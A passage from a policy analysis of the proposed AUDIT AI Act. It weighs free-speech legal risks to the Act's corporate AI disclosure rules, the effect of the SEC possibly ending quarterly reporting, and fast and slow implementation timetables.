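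The name of a venture, a debt and the share of spending that goes to one model supplier are plain facts about a company's finances. The AUDIT AI Act is meant to inform investors, which courts have long accepted as a reason for requiring companies to disclose facts, whereas the minerals rule had a humanitarian purpose. A company that disclosed "reliance on foreign frontier models" would be reporting where a supplier is based, without passing moral judgment, though it might complain that the disclosure makes it look disloyal.

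The governance provision is more exposed to a free-speech challenge because it would make companies give reasons and, by Faisal's account, publish their policies. The 2023 decision on the share-buyback rule, *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, gives some support to the requirement for reasons. An appeals court in New Orleans held that making companies explain their buybacks did not violate free speech, but it struck down the rule because the SEC had not answered comments about the rule's economic effects.

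Another decision of the New Orleans court is less threatening than it may look. In December 2024 the court struck down, by nine votes to eight, a Nasdaq rule that required companies to have directors from under-represented groups or explain why they did not. It held that existing securities law did not let the SEC approve such a rule. The AUDIT AI Act would remove that objection by giving the SEC explicit authority over AI governance disclosures.

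Requiring companies to publish an AI policy carries the greatest legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court in San Francisco ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined subjects like hate speech and misinformation, because it probably forced them to express opinions on contested questions. A company could avoid this problem by limiting its AI policy to testing and approvals. If the SEC required every policy to cover bias or job losses, the policies would be more informative, but the rule would be easier to challenge.

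The accounting study and the yearly report on trading would be nearly immune from lawsuits because they require nothing of companies.

However strong the rules are, the SEC might not fully defend them in court. It adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, and business groups and Republican-led states sued. A year later, under new leadership, the commissioners voted to stop defending those rules.

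### If companies stop reporting every quarter

The financing provision relies on quarterly reports, which the SEC may make optional. In 2026 it proposed letting companies report results twice a year. It received more than 200,000 comments, most of them from opponents, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change. The campaign expected the SEC to go ahead anyway. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other groups warned that the change would leave investors less well informed and raise their costs, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026).

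The SEC has required semiannual reports before, from 1955 until 1970, when it replaced them with the quarterly Form 10-Q. Persson (2026) warned in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that giving companies more options could make their reports less standardised. That would weaken the AUDIT AI Act in particular, since its financing provision is meant to let investors compare companies.

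If a large company formed a data-centre venture in January, investors would learn of it by about 10 May, because current rules give the company 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its report. If the company reported twice a year with the same 40-day deadline, they might not learn of it until 9 August.

The largest technology companies would probably keep reporting quarterly because their investors expect it. Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and fewer than 10% of companies had given them up by the end of 2015, according to *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017). Smaller companies with a lot of AI debt are more likely to stop reporting quarterly, and their investors may need frequent updates most. If the bill refers only to "annual and quarterly" reports, a company that files twice a year could argue that its mid-year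 report is neither. The sponsors could prevent this by referring to every periodic report a company files with the SEC.

### The earliest plausible timetable

The fast case below assumes that the sponsors reintroduce the bill in January 2027, both parties support it and the president signs it by mid-year. It also assumes that the SEC meets the 180-day deadline, White House reviews are short and no court delays the rules. Companies would then have about five months to prepare, as they did for the off-balance-sheet rules in 2003 and the cybersecurity rule in 2023.

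In the slow case, the bill becomes law as part of the defence bill at the end of 2027, and the SEC misses its deadline by 16 months, as it did with the minerals rule. A new president would take office in January 2029, before the SEC had finished, and might appoint commissioners more supportive of the rules. In either case, a successful lawsuit could delay compliance by years.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
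|---|---|---|
| Sponsors reintroduce the bill | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Banking Committee approves it | March 2027 | Summer 2027 |
| Both chambers pass it and the president signs | 30 June 2027 | 18 December 2027 |
| SEC proposes rules | September 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Public comment ends | November 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 180-day deadline | 27 December 2027 | 15 June 2028 |
| SEC adopts final rules | 27 December 2027 | October 2029 |
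| Rules apply to annual reports | Financial years ending from mid-June 2028 | Financial years ending from mid-March 2030 |
| Microsoft, whose year ends in June, first complies | Late July 2028 | Late July 2030 |
| Meta, whose year ends in December, first complies | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
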